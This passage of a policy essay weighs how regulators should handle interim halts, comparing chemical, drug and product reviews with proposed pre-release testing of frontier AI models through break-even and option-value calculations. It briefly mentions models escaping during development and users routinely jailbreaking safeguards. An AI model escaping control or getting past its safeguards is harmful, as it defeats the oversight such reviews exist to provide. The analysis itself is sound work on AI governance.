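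EPA has sped up some of this work. In August 2025 it announced that it was completing 53 risk assessments a month for chemicals made in small volumes, up from 15, and had cut that part of the backlog by more than 23 per cent (EPA 2025). Full reviews slowed down; the law firm Bergeson & Campbell counts 135 completed cases in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 165 the year before.

Restrictions became much more common after the reform. From then to April 2025, EPA reached 1,801 findings on new chemicals and new uses. It allowed 777 without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and stopped 23 altogether or until the company produced more information. EPA therefore restricted or stopped about 57 per cent of the cases it decided, whereas before the reform it had made findings on only about a fifth of submissions. A federal appeals court later cancelled nine of the orders behind the 23 stopped cases.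 The number of refusals may be higher, because companies withdrew 466 other notices, some probably because they expected a restriction.

The new default does not explain all of this. In fiscal year 2019, EPA allowed 267 chemicals without restrictions and 79 with them. In 2024, it allowed 40 without and 132 with. The statute was the same in both years, so the policies of the agency's leaders, or the mix of chemicals, must have made a large difference.

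Industry groups think the reform has held back useful products. The American Chemistry Council notes that companies file fewer notices than before 2016, and argues that unpredictable reviews push research and production abroad. Industry representatives also told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review can prolong exposure to a more dangerous one. This is a good argument against treating delay as harmless, although its strength depends on the chemical. The fall in filings is weaker evidence because higher fees may have contributed to it. According to EPA, valid notices fell from 413 in the 2018 fiscal year to 202 in 2019, just as the agency raised the standard filing fee from $2,500 to $16,000.

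Environmental groups blame the companies for the delays. *Myths and Facts on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a fact sheet by the Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups, counts 278 cases that had been waiting on industry for over a year as of April 2025, with an average wait of three years. In 78 of them, the company was disputing EPA's view of the risk, and in another 75 the two sides were negotiating the terms of an order. Those 153 cases are hard to attribute to industry alone, because EPA was also a party to the disagreement. In another 75, EPA was waiting for the company to sign an order, and in the remaining 50 it was waiting for the company to take some other action.

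EDF also argues that the old 90-day clock let unsafe chemicals onto the market, including PFAS, a family of very long-lasting compounds. This may be true of some newer PFAS, but companies were making the two most notorious ones, PFOA and PFOS, decades before the 1976 law. The available figures do not show how much illness the post-2016 restrictions prevented.

Congress kept the 90-day deadline, but it no longer has much force. According to EDF, if EPA misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. EPA can usually avoid even the refund, because its rules let a company voluntarily suspend the review period. EPA officials told GAO that they had obtained such suspensions in almost all cases and so did not consider themselves late. A company has reason to agree, since EPA could otherwise restrict the chemical for lack of information.

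Staffing was a large part of the problem. The office responsible for chemical reviews had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees in the 2022 fiscal year, but EPA estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022 the division reviewing new chemicals had only two specialists in human health risks. Congress had required the agency to examine everything without giving it enough people to do so, and companies and their customers had to wait. A body reviewing AI models with a similar shortage would be in a worse position, because a model can become outdated in less time than many of these chemical reviews took.

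### The voluntary review of AI models

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can offer the government up to 30 days' access, and the two choose together which trusted partners get it next. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

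The order has no rule for what happens if a reviewer is late or does not respond. On paper, the developer can release the model whenever it likes, because submitting it was never required. The 30-day limit applies to early access, counted back from a date the developer chooses, and does not require the government to reach a decision. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, so the public cannot check any rule for delays it may contain.

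A clause in the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause only prevents officials from citing that section as their authority for a licence, and the order leaves their powers under other laws intact. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to wait could not sue for a breach of the clause.

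OpenAI had to delay a release even before the framework was ready. It had planned to launch its GPT-5.6 models publicly on June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. Techopedia relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the models publicly without prior approval.

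The Trump administration worried that hostile governments or criminals might get OpenAI's models before US intelligence agencies had found the threats. Officials would approve customers case by case, but it was unclear how a customer could qualify, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

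The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models, and OpenAI met with officials. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the broad rollout (*Scoop*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

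The thirteen-day wait was short compared with a chemical review, but no deadline would have ended it if the testers had needed three months. OpenAI could legally have released the models anyway, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It would also have struggled to challenge the delay in court, because there seems to have been no formal order to challenge. An informal request with no time limit can work like a rule that suspends products by default, but without the hearing or written reasons that a statute might require.

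The executive order would not have solved this problem even if its framework had been running. Its 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, and OpenAI was waiting to expand the release from trusted partners to the public, a step for which the order sets no time limit.

### Two proposals for compulsory review

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body that government officials would oversee and the industry would mostly fund. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. At first, developers would voluntarily share their most capable models with the body for up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass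 them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body to be working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Hassabis does not say what happens if the body is late. During the voluntary stage, a developer could presumably release its model after 30 days. In the compulsory stage, an unfinished test does not count as a pass, so the model would apparently stay off the market, as a new chemical does now. This change in the default would be easy to miss, because the review might still last "up to 30 days".

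The plan addresses the staff shortage that slowed EPA. Industry money would pay for technical experts and enough computing power to test models on a large scale. But the companies awaiting the reviewer's decisions, including the one Hassabis runs, would help pay for it. Independent experts and open-source representatives on the board might limit these companies' influence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

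Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted compulsory testing from the start. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would give the Department of Energy 90 days from the bill becoming law to start a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights.

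Under the bill, nobody could deploy such a model, or publish it as open source, unless its developer was complying. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* puts the penalty at $1 million a day or more and describes it as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful if courts impose only the minimum, because a developer earning several hundred million dollars a month from the model could afford a penalty of about $30 million a month.

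Whether a slow review delays a release depends on what counts as compliance. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* describes models as "sidelined" until the developer has demonstrated compliance with the programme. If taking part and handing over the requested material is enough, a developer could release its model before the department had finished testing, and perhaps after a bad result. If compliance includes waiting for the results, the model would stay off the market until testing ended. Neither account mentions a deadline for the department to finish testing or a standard that models must meet. The bill would run the programme for seven years and require the department to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licences, within 360 days.

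| | Must the developer submit the model? | If the reviewer is late or silent |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No | The developer may release it |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Not by law | Nothing ended the wait until officials approved |
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | No | The developer may presumably release it |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | Yes | The model apparently stays off the US market |
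| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Unclear; it depends on what counts as complying |

A bill could borrow the drug-trial rule to fill these gaps. The developer could release its model after 30 days unless the reviewer objected in writing, which would block release until the reviewer withdrew the objection or a court overruled it. An overworked reviewer might then object to every model on day 29 to gain time. Requiring the reviewer to cite a specific test result or missing document for each objection would make that harder. For open weights, lawmakers might reasonably prefer to require a positive finding before release, since the weights can't be recalled afterward.

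Even a prompt review can miss dangers that appear only in use. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update, says testing before release is important but "not enough", and wants developers to report incidents afterwards. The FDA can put a drug trial on hold partway through because of what happens to the volunteers. A reviewer of AI models would need a similar power that also covers models still in development, because those can escape before a release review begins.

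## How a wrongful halt compares with a wrongful release

Every design for an interim halt trades some days when a safe product is wrongly halted for some days when a dangerous one is wrongly released. Counting the days cannot show which design is best, because a day without a safe heater is usually far less serious than a day with a lethal one. A fair comparison also requires estimates of how much harm each kind of day does and how likely the product is to be dangerous.

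### The break-even probability

Judges make this comparison whenever someone asks them for a preliminary injunction. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned it into a formula. A maker of surgical staplers had dropped its American distributor, which wanted the contract to continue until the trial. Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote that a judge who has to act on an incomplete record should choose the course that makes mistakes least costly. That means granting the injunction only if

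P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly agrees. Only irreparable harm counts, because a court can make up for other losses later. Harm to outsiders goes on whichever side it falls. Posner offered the formula as a summary of the four-part test that judges already used, not as a replacement for it.

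An agency deciding whether to halt a product can do a similar sum. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the expected harm from each day on the market if it is real, and B the loss from each day of halting the product if it is safe. The agency should halt the product when

pH > (1 − p)B

and the two sides are equal when p = B / (B + H). This is the break-even probability. It differs from Posner's formula in one respect, because his P is the chance of winning the lawsuit. A developer might win because the agency skipped a required step, even though its model is dangerous.

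Suppose, using invented figures, that halting a safe frontier model costs its developer and users $30 million a day. If the model is dangerous, each day on the market carries a 2 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss, so the expected daily loss, H, is $20 million. The break-even probability is 30 / (30 + 20), or 60 per cent, and the agency should halt the model only if it thinks the probability of danger is higher than that. If the possible loss is $100 billion, H rises to $2 billion and the break-even probability falls to about 1.5 per cent.

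The table shows how the break-even probability changes with the stakes, keeping the daily chance of a loss at 2 per cent.

| Daily loss from halting a safe model | Possible loss of $1 billion | Possible loss of $10 billion | Possible loss of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 33% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| $30 million | 60% | 13% | 1.5% |
| $100 million | 83% | 33% | 4.8% |

A judge who requires the agency to show that it will probably win is in effect using a break-even probability of 50 per cent, whatever the stakes. This is right only if a day of wrongful halt does about as much harm as a day of wrongful release.

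### Adding the clock

So far the formula covers a single day, but a default applies until the court rules. Suppose that rulings take 30 days on average and follow an exponential distribution, meaning that the chance of a ruling on any given day does not depend on how long the case has lasted. Half of the rulings then arrive within 21 days, but one in twenty takes longer than 90.

The share of cases still undecided after t days is e^(−t/30). If halts lapse after 14 days, about 63 per cent of halted products are released before a ruling, compared with about 14 per cent if halts lapse after 60 days. These shares depend heavily on how quickly the court rules.

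| Average time to a ruling | Freed by a 14-day lapse | Freed by a 60-day lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 25% | 0.2% |
| 30 days | 63% | 14% |
| 90 days | 86% | 51% |
| 180 days | 93% | 72% |

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economics paper on when to pause AI development, observes that each rule for a pause fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. The same is true of rules for suspending hazardous products. If a suspension lapses after a set period, the public bears the risk of a slow court, whereas if it lasts until the ruling, the developer bears that risk.

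The next table combines the clock with the daily costs to give the expected total cost of each default, in millions of dollars. It assumes that halting a safe model loses $30 million a day, that a ruling takes 30 days on average, and that the court rules correctly.

| Chance that the danger is real, and possible loss | Halt stands | 60-day lapse | 14-day lapse | No halt before the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
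| 33%, $1 billion | 600 | 546 | 349 | **200** |
| 80%, $1 billion | **180** | 221 | 368 | 480 |
| 1%, $100 billion | 891 | 852 | 709 | **600** |
| 5%, $100 billion | **855** | 1,145 | 2,200 | 3,000 |

The figures assume that the loss could happen repeatedly. If it could happen only once, leaving a dangerous model on the market would cost over a third less, but the cheapest default in each row would stay the same.

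A lapse is never the cheapest choice in the table. Unless something changes during the case, a halt is either worth keeping until the court rules or not worth starting. Faster rulings reduce the cost of choosing the wrong default but do not change which default is cheapest. In the second row, a 14-day lapse costs $188 million more than letting the halt stand. The difference falls to about $25 million if rulings take 10 days on average and rises to about $770 million if they take 90 days.

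Supporters of a lapse therefore need a reason that the simple sum leaves out, such as that the agency may have no idea how likely the danger is. With a possible loss of $1 billion, letting every halt stand costs $900 million if the model is safe, and having no interim halt costs $600 million if it is dangerous. A lapse after about 15 days limits the expected cost to $360 million in either case. With a possible loss of $100 billion, the same reasoning gives a lapse after about 126 days. In general, this cautious approach sets the lapse so that the share of products it frees equals the break-even probability.

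Another reason is that the agency's decision whether to go to court can indicate how strong its case is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all halts are justified. The agency goes to court over 90 per cent of the justified halts but only 40 per cent of the mistaken ones, because its lawyers drop weak cases. The halt is then justified in 69 per cent of the cases that reach a court and 14 per cent of those dropped. If the break-even probability is 60 per cent, a halt should stand if the agency goes to court and lapse if it doesn't.

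British food law roughly follows this calculation. The Clean Air Act fits it less well because an order can also lapse when a judge has not ruled. That delay may be due to a crowded calendar, which has no bearing on whether the refinery is dangerous.

### Why waiting has a value of its own

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions that cannot be reversed, such as developing a wilderness. A government that preserves a valley this year can still dam it next year, but it cannot restore the old valley after flooding it. If people may learn more about the valley's worth in the meantime, preserving it has extra value, even for someone who does not mind taking risks. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

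The same extra value applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would be worth $10 billion to the world if it is safe, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous. A dangerous model would do $100 million of damage a day for as long as people could use it, up to a total of $100 billion. Tests that take 30 days will show whether the model is safe, and each day of delay costs $30 million if it is. The table gives the results of three choices, in billions of dollars.

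| | Publish the weights now | Offer a hosted model now, and cut it off if the tests fail | Wait 30 days for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the model is safe (95%) | +10 | +10 | +9.1 |
| If the model is dangerous (5%) | −100 | −3 | 0 |
| Expected result | +4.5 | +9.35 | +8.6 |

Waiting is worth $4.1 billion more than publishing the model at once, although publishing at once has an expected result above zero and so would be better than never publishing. For a hosted model, immediate release is slightly better than waiting, because the developer can cut off access on day 30 and limit the damage to a month. The model and the chance of danger are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the developer can take the model back.

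A statute could therefore reasonably have two defaults. A ban on publishing weights could stand until the court rules, while a halt on hosted access could lapse unless the agency goes to court.

The argument for waiting depends on learning something during the delay. If the tests would settle nothing, delaying a safe model by 30 days would cost $900 million, and the developer would still face the same gamble. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the value of waiting cannot exceed the value of the information in the overall decision. In the example, even a test that instantly gave the right answer would raise the expected result only from $4.5 billion to $9.5 billion, so no delay could be worth more than $5 billion. An agency that wants a long halt should be able to say which tests it will run and when they will finish.

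Waiting can also prevent learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which happens as time passes, from learning by doing, which happens as a technology spreads. A full halt rules out any evidence that only wide use can provide. Wider use may produce more evidence, but it could also spread a danger that nobody can reverse. Hosting a model for a few thousand closely monitored users is a reasonable middle course, as long as that many users cannot cause the feared disaster.

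Halting one model may also protect the public for less time than the halt lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been on average four months behind the best closed ones in its index of general capabilities. If a dangerous skill follows the same pattern, anyone may be able to download an equally capable model about four months after the first one appeared. A year-long halt would then add little protection in its last eight months, unless the government had used the time to strengthen defences or restrict the open models too. The index combines many kinds of task, though, so the gap in a specific skill such as hacking could be longer or shorter.

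### What a wrongful halt can destroy

A halt can also do irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about policy costs in general, and the stapler case illustrates it. The injunction only required Hospital Products to keep its distributor, but the company filed for bankruptcy two months later. Judge Swygert, who dissented, thought the injunction might have helped destroy a firm that no court-ordered bond could replace. Posner doubted the company's claim that the injunction had caused the bankruptcy, because the company had never asked the trial judge to lift the injunction.

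Even large AI companies can suffer losses that outlast an order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Commerce's export letter of June 2026 arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the national security concern. Businesses that had built software around Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had no time to move elsewhere before the shutdown that evening, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

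The halt also came while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* described how awkward it was to ask investors for a valuation near $1 trillion with a key product off the market. Anthropic later warned in its prospectus that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their final outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Reuters gives no dollar figure for the June losses, so there is no public estimate of B even for the best-known halt of an AI model.

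A developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of B, which could be much smaller or much larger. If the developer's customers switch to a rival, much of what it loses becomes the rival's gain. Posner treated bankruptcy similarly, counting the expense of the proceedings but not the shareholders' whole loss, much of which came from the failure of the business itself. On the other hand, a hospital may get far more value from a model than it pays for it, and the developer's accounts do not include that difference.

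Delay does more commercial damage when a model's lead is short. Epoch AI measured how long each top model led its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, but the next 17 leaders, through June 2026, led for a median of about seven weeks. A 45-day order would use up nearly all of a typical lead, and the June suspension of nearly three weeks would use up about two fifths. Customers may never come back to a model that returns after rivals have overtaken it.

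These figures probably exaggerate the threat to a company, because they measure how long a model leads, not how long its developer does. Three of the six longest leads Epoch lists ended when OpenAI's next model overtook its previous one. One of them, GPT-5's, ended when GPT-5 Pro scored about half a point higher, well within the margin of error. Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

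A short halt looks less ruinous by Epoch AI's measure of overall progress. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.7 points in 45 days. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are more than eight points apart. A developer that can keep working on its next model during the halt may soon recover. If the order also covers development and internal use, as the FRONTIER Act allows, the developer could fall further behind each time the order is renewed.

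Some of the most important users defend computer networks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using that model to find and fix bugs. The timing suggests that AI contributed to the increase but does not prove it. The June order did not cover Mythos Preview, so the monthly total does not show how much the halt harmed defenders. But halting a model that defenders relied on would leave some flaws for attackers to find first.

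Because this defensive work is useful even if the model is dangerous, H should be the harm the model does minus the good. In the first example, if $10 million of the daily value is defensive work that would continue on a dangerous model, H falls from $20 million to $10 million and the break-even probability rises from 60 to 75 per cent. H should also include only the danger that this model adds. According to Semafor, a group of experts told the White House that Fable 5 was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. If they were right, halting it did little to stop attackers who could use another model.

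### Where the formula is weakest

Nobody knows the value of p. Swygert objected in his dissent that the majority never explained how to measure the probability or either harm, and he doubted that anyone could put numbers on them. He also expected lawyers to add calculations to ordinary arguments to make them look more rigorous. An agency can look up how often a type of heater has caught fire, but no comparable record exists for the chance that a new AI model will enable someone to engineer a virus.

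A judge does not always need an exact estimate, however. If the break-even probability is 1.5 per cent, estimates ranging from 5 to 80 per cent all support a halt, and if it is 60 per cent, estimates ranging from 5 to 40 per cent all weigh against one. The formula is least useful when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, though a judge can still see which disagreement matters. Asking experts for a range before they learn the threshold would make it harder for them to choose a number that produces the answer they want.

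The possibility of enormous losses is a more serious problem. Anthropic told investors in a filing for its share sale that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the danger is. But if someone values the loss from human extinction at $1,000 trillion and keeps the other numbers from the first example, the break-even probability falls to about 1.5 in a million. No test could make most people that confident that a model is safe, so following the formula would keep every frontier model off the market indefinitely.

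Someone could also reverse this conclusion by supposing that the halted model might prevent a pandemic or stop a worse model from escaping. The answer would then depend on which imagined disaster was assigned the greater harm. Lawmakers can avoid this by allowing a catastrophe to count only when there is specific evidence for it, such as a test in which the model completed a dangerous step that earlier models could not.

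Even when the evidence is credible, most halts will be mistaken if the threshold is low. If an agency halts 100 models that each have a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, about 98 will probably be safe. The formula still supports those halts when the possible loss is $100 billion. But officials would have to defend a record in which almost every halt was mistaken, and developers would have good reason to treat the next warning as another false alarm.

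The formula also assumes that the agency must either halt the model or do nothing. Hanemann found that some conclusions about the value of waiting have to change when people can choose among many levels of development, and partial restrictions on an AI model raise the same issue. In the first example, suppose the developer could block hacking requests, which would cost $3 million a day if the model is safe and remove 80 per cent of the harm if it is dangerous. Two thresholds then replace the single one of 60 per cent. The agency should do nothing if the probability that the model is dangerous is below about 16 per cent, impose the partial restriction if it is between about 16 and 87 per cent, and halt the model completely if it is higher.

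Koh and Sanguanmoo make a more general case for intermediate measures. In their model, a regulator limits how far a developer can expand a technology in each period and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives society the best guaranteed result when the developer may know more than the regulator and care too little about harm to others. The developer may expand more slowly than the limit allows, which never makes society worse off in the model because the developer has private reasons for caution. The regulator must still start with some estimate of the danger, so not knowing p remains a problem. They also treat every expansion as irreversible, which is more accurate for published weights than for hosted access.

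Partial restrictions work only if users can't get around them. Semafor's Reed Albergotti wrote that "no AI model has ever avoided being jailbroken", meaning that users have always found ways past the safeguards. If blocking hacking requests removed only 20 per cent of the harm, the partial restriction would be the best option only when the chance of danger was between about 43 and 63 per cent. A developer that wants to avoid a full halt therefore needs to show how often people get past its safeguards, and an agency needs to test that claim before relying on it.

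## Whether courts can rule in time

How much harm each default causes depends on how long the court takes, which depends on what the judge has to decide. A temporary restraining order takes days, a preliminary injunction usually takes weeks or months, and a final judgment can take years.

### Three speeds

In an emergency, appeals courts can act as quickly as trial judges. On December 9, 2024, TikTok asked the federal appeals court in Washington to block a law that threatened to shut the app down, and the court refused four days later (D.C. Circuit, 2024). But the judges had ruled on the law itself only the week before, so they had little new material to review.

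The US federal courts' main tables on the length of civil cases do not time preliminary injunctions separately, so individual cases have to serve as a guide. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon in March 2026, 17 days after suing, but the final ruling took 171 days. The judge delayed the injunction's effect by seven days, according to thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. In Europe, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, sued in November 2023 over a decision that put it under stricter EU competition rules. About twelve weeks later, a judge at the EU's General Court refused to suspend the decision. The court dismissed the case under a fast-track procedure eight months after ByteDance sued.

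*U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (U.S. Courts, 2026) has good US figures for final judgments, given as medians for the year to June 30, 2026.

| | All federal district courts | District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| From filing to the end of a civil case | 6.9 months | 7.1 months |
| From filing to a civil trial | 33.7 months | 66.4 months |

The encouraging figures in the first row come mostly from cases that ended without a trial. In the year to September 2025, only 1,462 of 355,243 civil cases reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* (2025). The medians also vary widely from year to year. The national median was 6.9 months, compared with 22.5 a year earlier. The higher figure was probably due to courts closing many old lawsuits in that earlier year, when the number of pending cases more than three years old fell by more than half.

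If halt cases ended at the ordinary pace and followed the exponential distribution used earlier, about 14 per cent would end within 45 days, when a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lapses. About 36 per cent would end within 135 days, when the first final order lapses. Urgent cases should move faster.

The trial figure for the District of Columbia is worrying because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would send cases there. At that pace, a lawsuit filed when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 would come to trial in September 2028. But a judge reviewing an order under the FRONTIER Act would normally decide from the agency's written record, without a trial. Anthropic's draft would have the judge decide every question afresh, which would require something closer to a trial.

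### The Denka chloroprene plant

On February 28, 2023, the US government sued Denka Performance Elastomer, whose plant in LaPlace, Louisiana, made the synthetic rubber neoprene. The plant released chloroprene, which EPA considers a likely carcinogen. Government lawyers relied on section 303 of the Clean Air Act, as they had at Limetree Bay, but this time EPA had not first issued its own order. On March 20 the government asked for a preliminary injunction to cut emissions immediately, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against Denka Performance Elastomer*.

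The injunction request was scheduled to go before the judge on June 14. Within ten days of receiving it, Denka filed a counterclaim attacking EPA's science, asked for more time and demanded documents and answers from the government, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Denka Performance Elastomer, LLC*. The judge then postponed the injunction hearing until the full trial. The Justice Department (2025) later described the postponement as effectively a refusal.

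The trial never took place. In May 2024 EPA published a stricter rule for chloroprene plants, and Denka proposed pausing the lawsuit until October 15 to see whether the rule had made the suit unnecessary. The government asked to reopen the case in September. In March 2025 the new administration dropped it, presenting the decision partly as a step against diversity programmes. By then the injunction request had been pending for almost two years, and no court had ruled on whether the plant was dangerous.

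The court was supposed to decide how urgent the danger was, and the judge may have seen less urgency than EPA did. Denka argued that even someone who breathed its emissions all day for 70 years would face a cancer risk of 5 in 10,000. If that risk builds up evenly, two years of exposure would add about 1.4 in 100,000 to each person's risk. EPA could answer that thousands of people lived nearby and that monitors had detected up to 14 times the level EPA recommended.

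Neither letting Denka's plant run by default nor closing it by default would have handled the case well. Only a court order could stop the emissions, so the plant could operate throughout the 741 days of the lawsuit. If EPA had been able to close it until the court ruled, Denka could have lost 741 days of operation without anyone proving that the emissions were dangerous.

The appeals court in Washington acted faster on EPA's new rule, which gave Denka 90 days to comply or apply for an extension. Denka asked for an emergency stay, and the judges refused on June 26, 2024, six weeks after EPA published the rule, according to EDF's *Appeals Court Refuses to Block EPA Action Slashing Toxic Air Pollution* (2024). Even so, government lawyers complained in September that residents would remain exposed until Denka complied.

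### The TikTok deadline

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok sued in May in a federal appeals court, where the law required challenges to be filed. On May 17 both sides proposed a timetable that would give them a ruling by December 6 and leave time to go to the Supreme Court.

The timetable gave both courts time to rule. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit heard the case on September 16 and upheld the law on December 6, the date the parties had requested. TikTok petitioned the Supreme Court on December 16, and the justices agreed two days later to hear the case, according to the *Joint Appendix* (2024). They also upheld the law on January 17, 2025, completing the two courts' review in a little over eight months.

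These courts had advantages that a judge reviewing an emergency halt would lack. Everyone knew the deadline 270 days ahead. The main dispute was about constitutional law, so the courts didn't need to hold a trial. TikTok had strong reason to hurry, because the ban would start if it did nothing. The government expected to win, so it had little reason to avoid an early ruling.

The court ruled in time, but on January 20 President Trump told officials not to enforce the law for 75 days, so the ruling did not settle what happened to the app.

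### Nine years of Zen Magnets

Zen Magnets sold sets of small, very strong magnetic balls. If a child swallows two or more, the balls can pull together through the walls of the intestine and perforate it. In August 2012, staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission brought a case inside the agency against Zen and two other distributors, asking for a recall. The other two settled in 2014.

| Stage | Period | Length |
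|---|---|---|
| The agency's administrative judge hears the case | August 2012 to March 2016 | 43 months |
| The commissioners decide the staff's appeal | May 2016 to October 2017 | 18 months |
| A federal district judge reviews their decision | November 2017 to June 2018 | 7 months |
| Further motions, then a federal appeal | June 2018 to August 2020 | 26 months |
| The commission announces the recall | August 2021 | 12 months later |

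The outcome changed at each stage of the Zen Magnets case. The administrative judge let Zen keep selling its magnets with proper warnings, but the commissioners overruled him and ordered a recall. In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2018), district judge Jackson found their reasoning adequate but threw out the decision because one commissioner's public remarks about Zen showed bias. Bacharach's opinion for the appeals court, *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), found no unconstitutional bias. The recall covered 10 million magnets, according to CPSC's *Ingestion of High-Powered Magnetic Balls and Magnetic Cubes Poses Serious Risk* (2021).

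More than five of the nine years passed inside the agency, so the dispute would have lasted six years even if every federal court had ruled instantly. The commission had brought an ordinary hazard case, not an emergency one, and had no order stopping sales when the case began. During district court review, the two sides agreed to suspend the recall for 120 days, and later for another 120.

The dispute harmed both sides. HealthDay (2021) reports two deaths and at least 4,500 emergency-room cases from swallowing small magnets between 2009 and 2018. These figures cover every brand, so they do not show how many injuries a quicker recall of Zen's magnets would have prevented. *Court to CPSC*, by the law firm OFW Law, alleges that the agency asked shops to stop selling magnets and used the recall case to discourage further sales. If so, distributors faced a near-halt in sales years before any ruling.

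The commission had little more success with a general safety standard for magnets. It finished one in 2014, but an appeals court struck it down in 2016 because the findings behind it were incomplete. In 2025, the same court was deciding a challenge to the replacement standard (Moritz, 2025, *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*).

### Whether fast rulings are good rulings

Some of the best evidence on hurried safety decisions comes from drug reviews. Since the 1990s the FDA has had target dates for deciding on most new drugs. At the time of the study described here, it promised to decide 90 per cent of applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. The targets helped cut the average review from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*.

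Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined whether this speed led to more safety problems. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals were so rare that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the withdrawal estimate ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

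The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them in a letter to the same journal, but said that the FDA's records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held. In the corrected data, 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. That is about 13 drugs, so moving a few from one group to the other could change the result considerably. In 2012 Carpenter and three other co-authors reported the same pattern in another analysis, and suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

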